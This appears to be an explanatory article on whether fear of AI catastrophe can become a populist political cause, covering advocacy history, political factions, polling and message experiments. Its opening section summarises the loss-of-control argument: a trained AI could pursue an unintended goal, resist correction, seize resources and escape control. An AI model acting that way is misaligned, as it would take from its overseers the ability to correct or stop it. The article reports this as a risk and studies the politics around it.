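# Populist Framing of AI Risk: Can Fear of Catastrophe Become a Mass Political Cause?

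## AI risk, its advocates and what populism means

Populist framing of AI risk is the recent practice of presenting the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence as something that a powerful few impose on everyone else. For about two decades, the people most worried that AI could end in catastrophe were researchers, philosophers and donors who mostly talked to one another and, when they wanted something done, to executives and officials. Since 2023, many of them have addressed the public instead, and have met a much larger group of people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, harm to children and higher power bills. Campaigners and politicians, most visibly in the United States, now combine these worries in anti-elite, nationalist, religious and economic language.

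### The argument for catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. The argument starts with AI companies' attempts to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. Developers train such a system instead of writing out the rules by which it acts. They adjust it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure of success, which can differ from what they wanted. People notice and correct a weak system that pursues the wrong goal, but a system far more capable than its makers could resist correction and take over resources that humans need, and they might not get a second attempt. Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI scientists about the future of their field, summarized the argument in TIME in 2023 by comparing such AI to a species that is to humans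 as humans are to chimpanzees, with goals that conflict with ours.

Loss of control is the best-known way AI could cause a catastrophe, but specialists also identify others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four risks: people using AI to do deliberate harm, competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, accidents inside careless organisations, and "rogue" AI that escapes control.

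### Why early advocates kept to experts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, arguably did more than any other group to shape this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Around 2003 he concluded that he had been wrong, and MIRI turned to what is now called alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's staff then spent most of their time on alignment research and on reaching technical people who might do more of it. The plan did not involve voters, because if the danger was a technical problem, a small number of able people could solve it on their own.

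Much of the money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. Its largest AI funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. When Holden Karnofsky, then its head, made AI risk a priority in 2016, he wanted top machine-learning researchers to take the lead. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he warned that efforts to raise the profile of the subject had already contributed to inaccurate press coverage, which could lead to "premature and/or counterproductive regulation". He said he would probably give less attention to job losses because they would come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract other funders.

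That ranking made sense for a donor looking for neglected problems, but it later became a political disadvantage. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) recalls that when she told AI safety people in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effects on work, they dismissively replied that they did not worry much about short-term harms.

Advocates also feared that publicity would start a race. *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Tomasik, 2013) reported a friend's warning that governments might begin competing sooner if they took the idea seriously, leaving less time for safety work. Tomasik considered promoting international cooperation without explaining why, but judged the danger small because films had already spread the idea of superpowerful AI and because governments cannot verify a treaty about a technology they do not understand. *AGI and Mainstream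 Culture*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, argued for keeping the subject out of the mainstream if at all possible. It argued that the subject seemed laughable as long as the public associated it with *The Terminator*, and that this ridicule gave advocates more time.

By the end of 2022 some insiders had begun to doubt all this. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed the reasons her colleagues gave for never trying to slow the technology: less careful countries and companies would take the lead, friends in the AI labs would feel betrayed, and only an intellectual elite could follow the argument. Her evidence against the last reason was anecdotal. She had explained the risk to Uber drivers and to her therapist, and the conversations had gone fine.

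Her reply on the race was more formal. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build powerful AI. A country gives up 1 unit to build, and if it builds alone it takes 10 units from the other. With no risk of disaster, each country does better by building whatever its rival does, which is the arms race that people feared. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which both instead lose 10 units. Building alone is then worth −1 on average (even odds of gaining or losing 10, minus the 1 unit given up to build), while if neither builds, neither loses anything. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10. So each country should do whatever it expects the other to do.

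Grace says she made the numbers up, but the model shows that the fear of publicity depended on audiences learning only that AI will be powerful, which gives them a reason to race. If they also come to believe that AI is likely to kill them, they have a reason to stop.

Some evidence supported the fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 Transformer article on the movement's politics, says the book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were well-placed insiders of the kind the advocates had hoped to win over, so the episode is about as much evidence against quiet expert persuasion as against publicity.

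When ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, AI risk advocates had prepared little. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a volunteer organiser wrote that the movement's thinkers "had very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. A researcher at an AI company had expected the quality of debate to fall once the subject went mainstream, and had chosen to advise people making important decisions instead. Another participant rejected the complaint, arguing that twenty years of groundwork had made extinction a semi-respectable worry among top scientists and had helped win British government funding. One commenter guessed that a populist movement against AI itself could have millions of supporters, but added that a small and powerful elite could still ignore them.

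### The turn to the public

In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in TIME, for a general audience, that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being to die shortly afterwards. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce a new model, under an enforced international agreement. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week. Later that spring, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".

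The reception surprised MIRI's staff, who had expected non-specialists to respond less sensibly. They had also lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and they prioritized policy and communications over research. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. One colleague disagreed in a dissent attached to the strategy update, expecting more from influencing decision-makers at the labs than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

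In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. According to Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), the book argues that an AI able to reprogram and retrain itself would soon far exceed human intelligence and wipe humanity out, probably as a side effect of pursuing some goal we could not understand. Soares toured with the book and in March 2026 spoke at a street protest in San Francisco, a tactic that groups such as PauseAI had already adopted. A month before the protest, he and Yudkowsky had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices.

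None of this was populist in itself. Yudkowsky's article addressed its demands to governments. An extinction message, meaning public communication that leads with the claim that AI could kill everyone, describes a danger to AI company executives as well as their customers, so it doesn't have to name an enemy.

### Framing, salience and populism

Framing is presenting an issue so that one cause, one culprit and one remedy stand out. A data centre can be presented as a source of local tax revenue, a strain on the power grid or a billionaire's intrusion on a small town, and each framing suggests a different response. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. A voter may agree that AI could be catastrophic and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

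"Populism" is harder to define, since people often use the word as an insult for crowd-pleasing policies. The University of Oslo gives the definition that many political scientists now use: an ideology that divides society into "two homogeneous and antagonistic groups", the pure people and the corrupt elite, and that wants politics to express the general will of the people. The division is moral, in that populists object to the elite's character rather than to its economic position, as socialists do. Scholars call the ideology "thin" because it settles few other questions, so politicians can combine it with nationalism, socialism or religion. Its opposite is pluralism, the view that society consists of many groups whose differences are legitimate and who have to compromise. Populists can welcome experts who carry out what the people want, so long as the experts do not decide what that is.

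Sun adapts the idea to AI, defining AI populism as a worldview that sees AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" rather than just a normal technology. AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make the technology and push it on an unwilling public to lay people off and watch them. They care little whether ChatGPT is useful to a given person.

Her definition keeps the moral opposition between people and elite but is looser than the academic one. It leaves out the idea of a general will, and it covers neighbours who want to stop one building as well as people with a theory of who runs the country. It also doesn't require a belief in catastrophe, so someone who dismisses superintelligence as marketing hype can still be an AI populist. Because it is a reporter's description of people she had met, it is useful for recognising the attitude but much less useful for counting the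 people who hold it.

Populism differs from a technocratic approach, which seeks policy through experts, officials and negotiation. Two descriptions of losing control of a very capable AI show the difference. Karnofsky called it an "accident risk": programmers could specify a goal that doesn't match what they intend, the system could meet conditions they never tested, and its harmful behaviour could be hard to tell from clever behaviour. He thought the overall likelihood was not high, blamed nobody, and proposed research. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, told Blaze Media: "We are summoning the demon." He sees the issue as who controls the country, and says that at present "the tech bros run the deal". He blames them and wants the American people to take the decision back.

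The two styles also differ in temperament. *my week with the AI populists*, Sun's report from Washington in February 2026, describes Andy Masley, a leading effective altruist in the city. Masley worries about AI risk, yet he wrote what she considers the industry's best rebuttal of false claims about ChatGPT's water use. A populist campaigner might well have let the claims stand because they were attracting supporters.

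### The camps

Kate Gage, director of the Higher Ground Institute, sorts American AI politics into six factions. One, the pragmatists, works mainly on the text of bills. The other five appear throughout the debate over AI and the public.

The pro-industry right, or "Tech Right", argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, traces its election money to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who fund super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. AI safety groups want binding rules on the leading labs and support from both parties. They also have industry money behind them, including $40 million that Anthropic gave to one allied non-profit, and outsiders find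 this odd. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer, asked in effect what we would think if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

AI ethics critics focus on harms that people already suffer, especially people with little power. Like them, the Brookings Institution has argued that the safety camp's discourse often prioritises "abstract future scenarios" over present harm to marginalised communities. Gage finds that these critics have influence but spend nothing on elections.

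Left populists say the problem is who controls AI, and they want to make it embarrassing for any politician to take the industry's money. Gage lists tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors among the left populists' backers. Populists in Donald Trump's MAGA movement are also hostile to Big Tech, but they appeal to religion and nation as well. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a similar group, which it calls the Skeptics, who fear that AI will displace American workers and remake the economy around a few companies. But Trump has sided with the industry. In November 2025 Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who said the interests of Trump's main AI adviser were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". In *AI & Jobs*, the policy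 writer Anton Leicht expects that a Republican turn against AI would alienate much of the tech right.

People from different camps can attend the same meeting and still distrust each other. A conservative asked Sun whether the "doomers", critics' term for people who expect extinction, really cared about children or were pretending to because talk of extinction had not worked. She answered that it was probably some of both.

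In May 2026 Sun told the podcast Bankless that AI populism was rising extremely quickly but was not yet a primary force in American politics. Fear of catastrophe is further from becoming one than the general backlash against AI. People who hear the warning have to share the concern, and it has to matter enough to them to compete with rent and wages. Some of them must then act on it, for example by calling a representative or giving money, and organisations must find those people and keep them. Candidates have to gain or lose votes over the issue before the winners have much reason to turn it into policy. At any of these steps, someone may replace the original demand to halt superintelligence with an easier one.

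## What opinion polls show about concern over AI

Pollsters ask whether people support AI policies, such as checking models before release, how worried they are about AI, and how it compares with other problems. In the United States in 2026, large majorities back safety rules and about half of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, but only about one in a hundred names technology as the country's most important problem.

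### Agreement with safety rules

Perhaps the best-known figure comes from a survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Gallup asked a national sample of adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. The interviews ran from April 25 to May 5, 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals* (2026), so the figure is more than a year and a half old.

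The question is also very broad. It combines AI safety with data security, which people want from any website, and Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind. Someone who wants their bank details protected would choose the same answer as someone who wants to halt superintelligence. In the same poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most respondents probably did not have a halt in mind.

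The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a non-profit that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online about more specific choices on June 10 and 11, 2026. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards, while 8% preferred no regulation. The standards would require companies to guard against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Asked to choose between these standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. Respondents still preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%.

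Of these options, the ban is closest to what MIRI and the street protesters want. Most voters prefer it to doing nothing, but many switch to standards when offered that option. Support for "AI safety" is therefore weak evidence of support for a halt.

Just before the November 2026 midterm elections, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette published a poll on superintelligence. The firm had surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September and defined superintelligent AI as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over it.

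AIPI found much higher agreement, 82%, with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. But a person can agree with that and still welcome a superintelligence shown to be controllable, so the 58% is a better estimate of outright opposition.

A year earlier, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults on similar matters for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. The resulting report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause. The 2026 poll used a different question and population, so comparing the two does not show a decline.

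### How worried people are

The non-partisan Pew Research Center has the longest consistent polling series on concern about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the latest result, from 3,488 adults interviewed on June 22–28, 2026. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% were equally both, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

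Public concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. Since then it has been 51%, 50% and 52%. On this measure, the public is about as concerned as it was three years ago, although campaigners and reporters describe a fast-growing backlash.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 31% in 2021 to 55%, while concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47%. The share of all adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

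Unlike Pew, AIPI found that voters aged 18 to 34 were the least concerned group, at 41%, against 73% of those 65 and older. Pew's finding is more believable because Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, whereas AIPI relied on people who had signed up for web surveys, with perhaps 200 to 400 in each age group. Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University is also more consistent with Pew's finding. In it, 47% of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier (Gallup, 2026).

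Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast, though the size of the majority varies by poll. Pew Research Center found 63% in February 2026 (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and an AP-NORC poll found 64% in October (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A YouGov poll found 71% (TechRadar, *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*), but a September poll of voters found only half (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Depending on which two polls are compared, concern could appear to have risen or fallen sharply. The Pew and AP-NORC figures, taken eight months apart, differ by only one point, which suggests that little changed.

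Poll results depend even more on whether people have a middle option. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. In the Bentley survey, where people could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% did so and only 9% said it does more good. Much of the public is ambivalent, and a two-way question hides that. People in other countries are ambivalent too. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people.

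### Extinction or something nearer

The evidence mostly suggests that people who want superintelligence stopped are motivated more by immediate fears, such as losing their jobs, than by the fear that it will kill them.

In two 2026 surveys that each covered part of a list of 13 areas of life, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what effect AI would have over the next ten years. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected a negative effect on privacy, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected good than harm. The list did not include extinction or loss of control, so the results show only how the nearer worries compare with each other.

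Free-text answers show a similar pattern. Voters surveyed for the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* wrote dozens of negative comments and very few positive ones. One parent wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded a teenage daughter to hate her family. The institute concluded that multiple-choice answers can miss how strongly many people hate AI.

People say they worry about losing control of AI when pollsters raise it. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 adults surveyed in summer 2025 were at least somewhat concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". But that phrase could describe a bank that lets software refuse loans. The workforce non-profit JFF (2026) offered an even broader item, "overreliance on AI and/or loss of human control", which covers both a student who relies too much on a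 chatbot and a system that nobody can switch off. 46% chose it, about the same as for security risks, job losses and privacy.

A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 asked people to imagine that they were developing AI and began to see signs that it could destroy humanity. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 62% would stop and hope that other labs did too, while 38% would continue. Because respondents were asked to imagine seeing signs of danger, the poll measures what people would do if they were convinced of the danger, not how many already are.

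An April 2023 online survey of 2,444 adults by Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with roots in effective altruism, is a useful baseline for direct questions about how likely extinction is. In the survey, 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Asked for the most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% nuclear war. Most respondents (72%) worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Those who expected AI to do more harm than good in general worried most, and this expectation mattered more than whether they expected extinction.

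A YouGov poll from about the same time found that 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean that respondents thought extinction was likely, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. Almost anyone could be concerned in the second sense. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that none of these numbers should be treated as a measure of opinion today, but newer polls have the same ambiguity.

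A reported fall in concern about losing control of AI, from 67% to 36%, is not good evidence that this fear has since faded. The figures are attributed to polling by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take up AI as a cause, which surveyed over 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in 2025. Seismic's press release for that survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, does not mention the fall. *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, The Digital Speaker's account of the same survey, gives 67% as the share of parents who felt uneasy about AI romance. If the 67% came from there, the two figures come from questions on different subjects, put to different groups of people. Showing a trend would require answers to the same question at two dates.

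People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% called it that risky for themselves.

### How questions shape the answers

Some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. AIPI's three highest results all came from agree-or-disagree statements: 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control. When AIPI asked people to choose between two approaches to federal oversight, or to support or oppose a single proposal, the figures ranged from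 59% to 78%.

Those questions were about different policies, so acquiescence can't explain the whole gap. People are also unlikely to oppose an off switch if they haven't been told about any downside. AIPI is right that oversight won in every format, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

The same survey included a cleaner test, in which AIPI offered voters a ban on local data centres and changed only the alternative. In that test, 57% of voters chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, and 38% did when it was data centres with AI guardrails. A campaigner could quote either figure as the level of support for a ban.

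*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, reports that in March 2026, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose one because of AI, although the first question already covered job losses caused by AI. Mentioning AI apparently brought to mind a worry that the general question did not. Blue Rose also asked about optimism in two ways. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 39% to 18% on AI's long-term impact on society, but optimists led by 44% to 41% on the "future development" of AI.

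Sponsors have a stake in these choices. AIPI and the Future of Life Institute want strict rules, and groups with a policy goal usually ask about it in favorable terms. Their numbers can still be accurate. When AIPI asked a plain question about concern and excitement, 56% of respondents were more concerned than excited, close to Pew's 52%. AIPI also publishes its full wording. The bias is more likely to lie in which questions a sponsor asks and which answer it puts in the headline.

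Many poll respondents may have no real opinion about AI until somebody asks for one. Rethink Priorities called such answers "pseudo-opinions" in 2023. Annenberg has since tested for them by interviewing 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and measuring how well each person's first answer predicted the second, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The figure was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, almost the same as the 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is a report of behaviour. So Americans have a fairly stable general attitude to AI. Annenberg did not run this test on questions about superintelligence, where people have had less reason to form a view.

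### Republicans and Democrats

In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell after 2023 while Democrats' concern rose.

Democrats are so far modestly more concerned about AI than Republicans. The gap would now be large if both earlier trends had continued. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In Annenberg's latest wave, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, a slightly smaller gap than in the spring.

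The parties differ more about government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt that Washington can regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. It also reports a new partisan gap in confidence in AI companies. Annenberg found a wide partisan gap on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI, but that gap did not grow between its two survey waves.

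| Question | Earlier: Republicans / Democrats | Later: Republicans / Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 59% / 46% (2023) | 50% / 51% (June 2025) |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 70% / 54% (2024) | 61% / 74% (February 2026) |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 60% / 59% (2024) | 53% / 65% (February 2026) |
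| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 53% / 77% (February–March 2026) | 58% / 80% (June–July 2026) |

The change in confidence probably reflects views of the president as much as views of AI, since people were judging Joe Biden's government in 2024 and Donald Trump's in 2026. Democrats and Republicans differ less on questions that don't involve the current government. In AIPI's survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. Before the 2024 election, TIME reported a similar AIPI result, with 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans wanting policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities.

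Voters don't seem to associate AI firmly with either party. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 22% of both Democrats and Republicans answered "about the same" on AI regulation, far more cross-party agreement than on other subjects. The partisan gap on AI has widened on trust, but it is still small on worry and on the main safety demands.

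### Why large majorities have had little weight

Every month Gallup asks an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026, July results). The nearest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table shows that 1% of respondents named it in April 2026, under 0.5% from May to July, and 1% again from August to October. In October, 26% named the government and 17% the cost of living.

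With numbers this small, rounding alone could account for much of the change. The category may also miss some people, since a worker who fears AI will take her job might answer "unemployment". Even so, AI had not become a leading concern by the month before the midterms.

Blue Rose compared AI with a fixed set of issues, which is an easier test than asking people to name issues themselves. AI ranked 29th out of 39 in its March 2026 deck, and had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. The deck gives no date or sample for the ranking. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* adds that AI had overtaken guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. An issue that ranks low can still matter to politicians. Few candidates would feel safe ignoring abortion, for example, because some voters care about it intensely.

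A large majority can have little effect on an election if few people choose a candidate on the issue. Imagine 100 voters who match Gallup's figures, split 50 to 50 between two candidates who have ignored AI. One candidate then comes out for safety rules, which 80 voters favour, and her rival for speed, which nine favour. If only one voter will choose a candidate on this issue, she can gain at most one vote, for a lead of 51 to 49. If AI companies then pay for adverts about crime or taxes that cost her two votes, she loses 49 to 51, even though 80 voters still agree with her about AI.

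Now suppose that ten voters will choose a candidate based on AI, in roughly the same proportions: eight for rules, one for speed and one unsure. About half of the eight already supported her, so she gains the other four. If she loses the one who wants speed and the adverts still cost her two votes, she wins 51 to 49. Opinions about AI are the same in both cases, and only the number of people who vote on the issue differs.

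The number of deciding voters is invented, and the first case is somewhat pessimistic, since people can vote on an issue without calling it the country's biggest problem. But the example explains why a politician might praise AI safety in a speech and avoid a bill the industry is prepared to fight. It also shows why the Politico poll doesn't support Wilkins's conclusion that an anti-AI presidential candidate would crush a pro-AI one, which would follow only if voters chose their president based on AI.

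Voters may come to care more about AI. In AIPI's survey, 74% expected it to become a more important political issue. In a discussion published by The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, Kobe Yank-Jacobs and the magazine's political data director, Lakshya Jain, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. Voters in The Argument's poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make the rest of the public care.

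## Experiments on which messages move people to act

Polls are a poor guide for campaigners choosing what to say to make voters care more about AI, because people can share a worry and still do nothing about it. Experiments are a better guide because researchers assign people at random to different messages, so any later difference between the groups comes from the messages or from chance. Few such experiments deal with AI risk. Extinction ranks last in both studies that compare it with other harms, but neither establishes how far behind it is or why.

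### How extinction compares with other harms

The most relevant experiment is a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. It preregistered the trial, recording its plan in advance so that it could not easily pick a flattering analysis afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports the scores on the lab's mobilisation index. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

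The post gives no formula for the index, but a top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set the most effective harm at 100 and measured the others against it. Extinction's score of 14 is therefore probably relative to the top score, not the percentage of readers who would act. The same scores could then describe a huge difference or a small one. If 30% of people who read about environmental harms are willing to act, and the index compares such shares directly, only about 4% of those who read about extinction are willing. A campaigner should then drop extinction altogether. But the index might instead compare how much each text increases the share of people willing to act. If 25% would be willing without reading anything, the environmental text adds 5 percentage points and the extinction text adds 14% of that, or 0.7 points, which brings the shares to 30% and just under 26%. The choice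 of text would then hardly matter.

The petition doesn't settle this, because the reported figure covers everyone in the trial. The post doesn't include a separate count of how many people signed after reading about extinction.

The groups were probably not large either. Nadel (2025), the lab's director, planned eight conditions in the funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the lab kept to that number, each group had about 430 people, and chance alone could shift a group's signing rate by about four percentage points either way. Harms with similar scores could easily switch ranks if the experiment were repeated, though the gap between first and last is less likely to be due to chance.

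Social Change Lab also has ties to the climate movement. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and its funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Random assignment prevents this background from affecting who read which text, but it could have influenced the texts themselves, and the environmental one may have been better. A repeat by another group with its own texts would help to rule that out. The ranking may also have changed since the experiment. The researchers noticed more anger about child safety in participants' written answers during the peak week of a scandal over people using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make fake nude images.

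Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. Participants were also more willing to act on present harms and on behalf of others, especially people they felt responsible for. The lab had expected anger to matter, and in Waging Nonviolence (2025) it had listed grievances first among five ingredients of a successful movement. But researchers cannot assign anger to participants the way they assign a text. People already inclined to sign petitions against technology companies may also get angry with them more easily, in which case making other people angry would achieve less than the result implies.

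If anger does cause action, a lack of it could explain much of the low score for extinction. People find it hard to be angry without someone to be angry at, and an extinction message doesn't have to blame anyone. A populist version that blamed company executives for gambling with people's lives might do better, but the post reports no test of one.

An American study found a different order at the top of the ranking but the same result at the bottom. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 people online on October 20 and 21, 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most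 compelling and falls when they pick it as the least, so a score of zero means that the two balance.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

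Forcing people to choose stops them from calling every message important, but it also guarantees that some theme comes last, even if all six would move people. Participants in this study also only picked messages, which is a weak test because people often misjudge what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate adverts on 350,000 Facebook users. People had said beforehand that gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but in practice urgent commands with pictures of climate damage worked best.

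Each theme was also tested with only three messages, so a single message could shift its average considerably. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. The score for existential risk depends just as heavily on three sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that theme mattered more than style, but they accept that they tested only a few of the many possible messages.

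They conclude that people respond to what is concrete and immediate in their lives. The result for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit this well. Almost none of the respondents can have lived through an attack with such weapons, and an AI-assisted one would be a catastrophe, yet messages about it beat those about inequality and mental health. The weapons messages did especially well with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Perhaps people take a catastrophe more seriously when it has a human culprit.

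The paper's authors work in advocacy and communications. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one at the campaign agency Blue State and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue for a public movement before presenting any data, and they recommend the kind of campaign that Seismic exists to promote. They describe their method in enough detail for a sceptic to repeat the test.

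### The two receptive groups

Trippenbach and colleagues also name two groups as the easiest to mobilise. The groups come from Seismic's 2025 survey of five countries, in which people placed themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions. A computer analysis combined related questions and sorted respondents with similar answers into 20 clusters. The researchers picked out five whose members were more likely to take civic action and were either more worried about some aspect of AI or more exposed to it at work, then focused on two of those five.

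"Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, are educated, politically active and keen users of AI. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, tend to be older, richer and socially progressive. They worry more about society than about their own jobs. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

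The two groups sound promising, though the researchers chose them because they were already concerned and active. The message test used a separate sample and did not compare how the two groups responded, so it is still a guess that a campaign would move them more than other people. They are also an odd base for a populist movement, since one group likes the technology and the other is fairly affluent. The survey found more concern about AI among people on lower incomes, who tend to distrust institutions more.

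### Why extinction might be hard to act on

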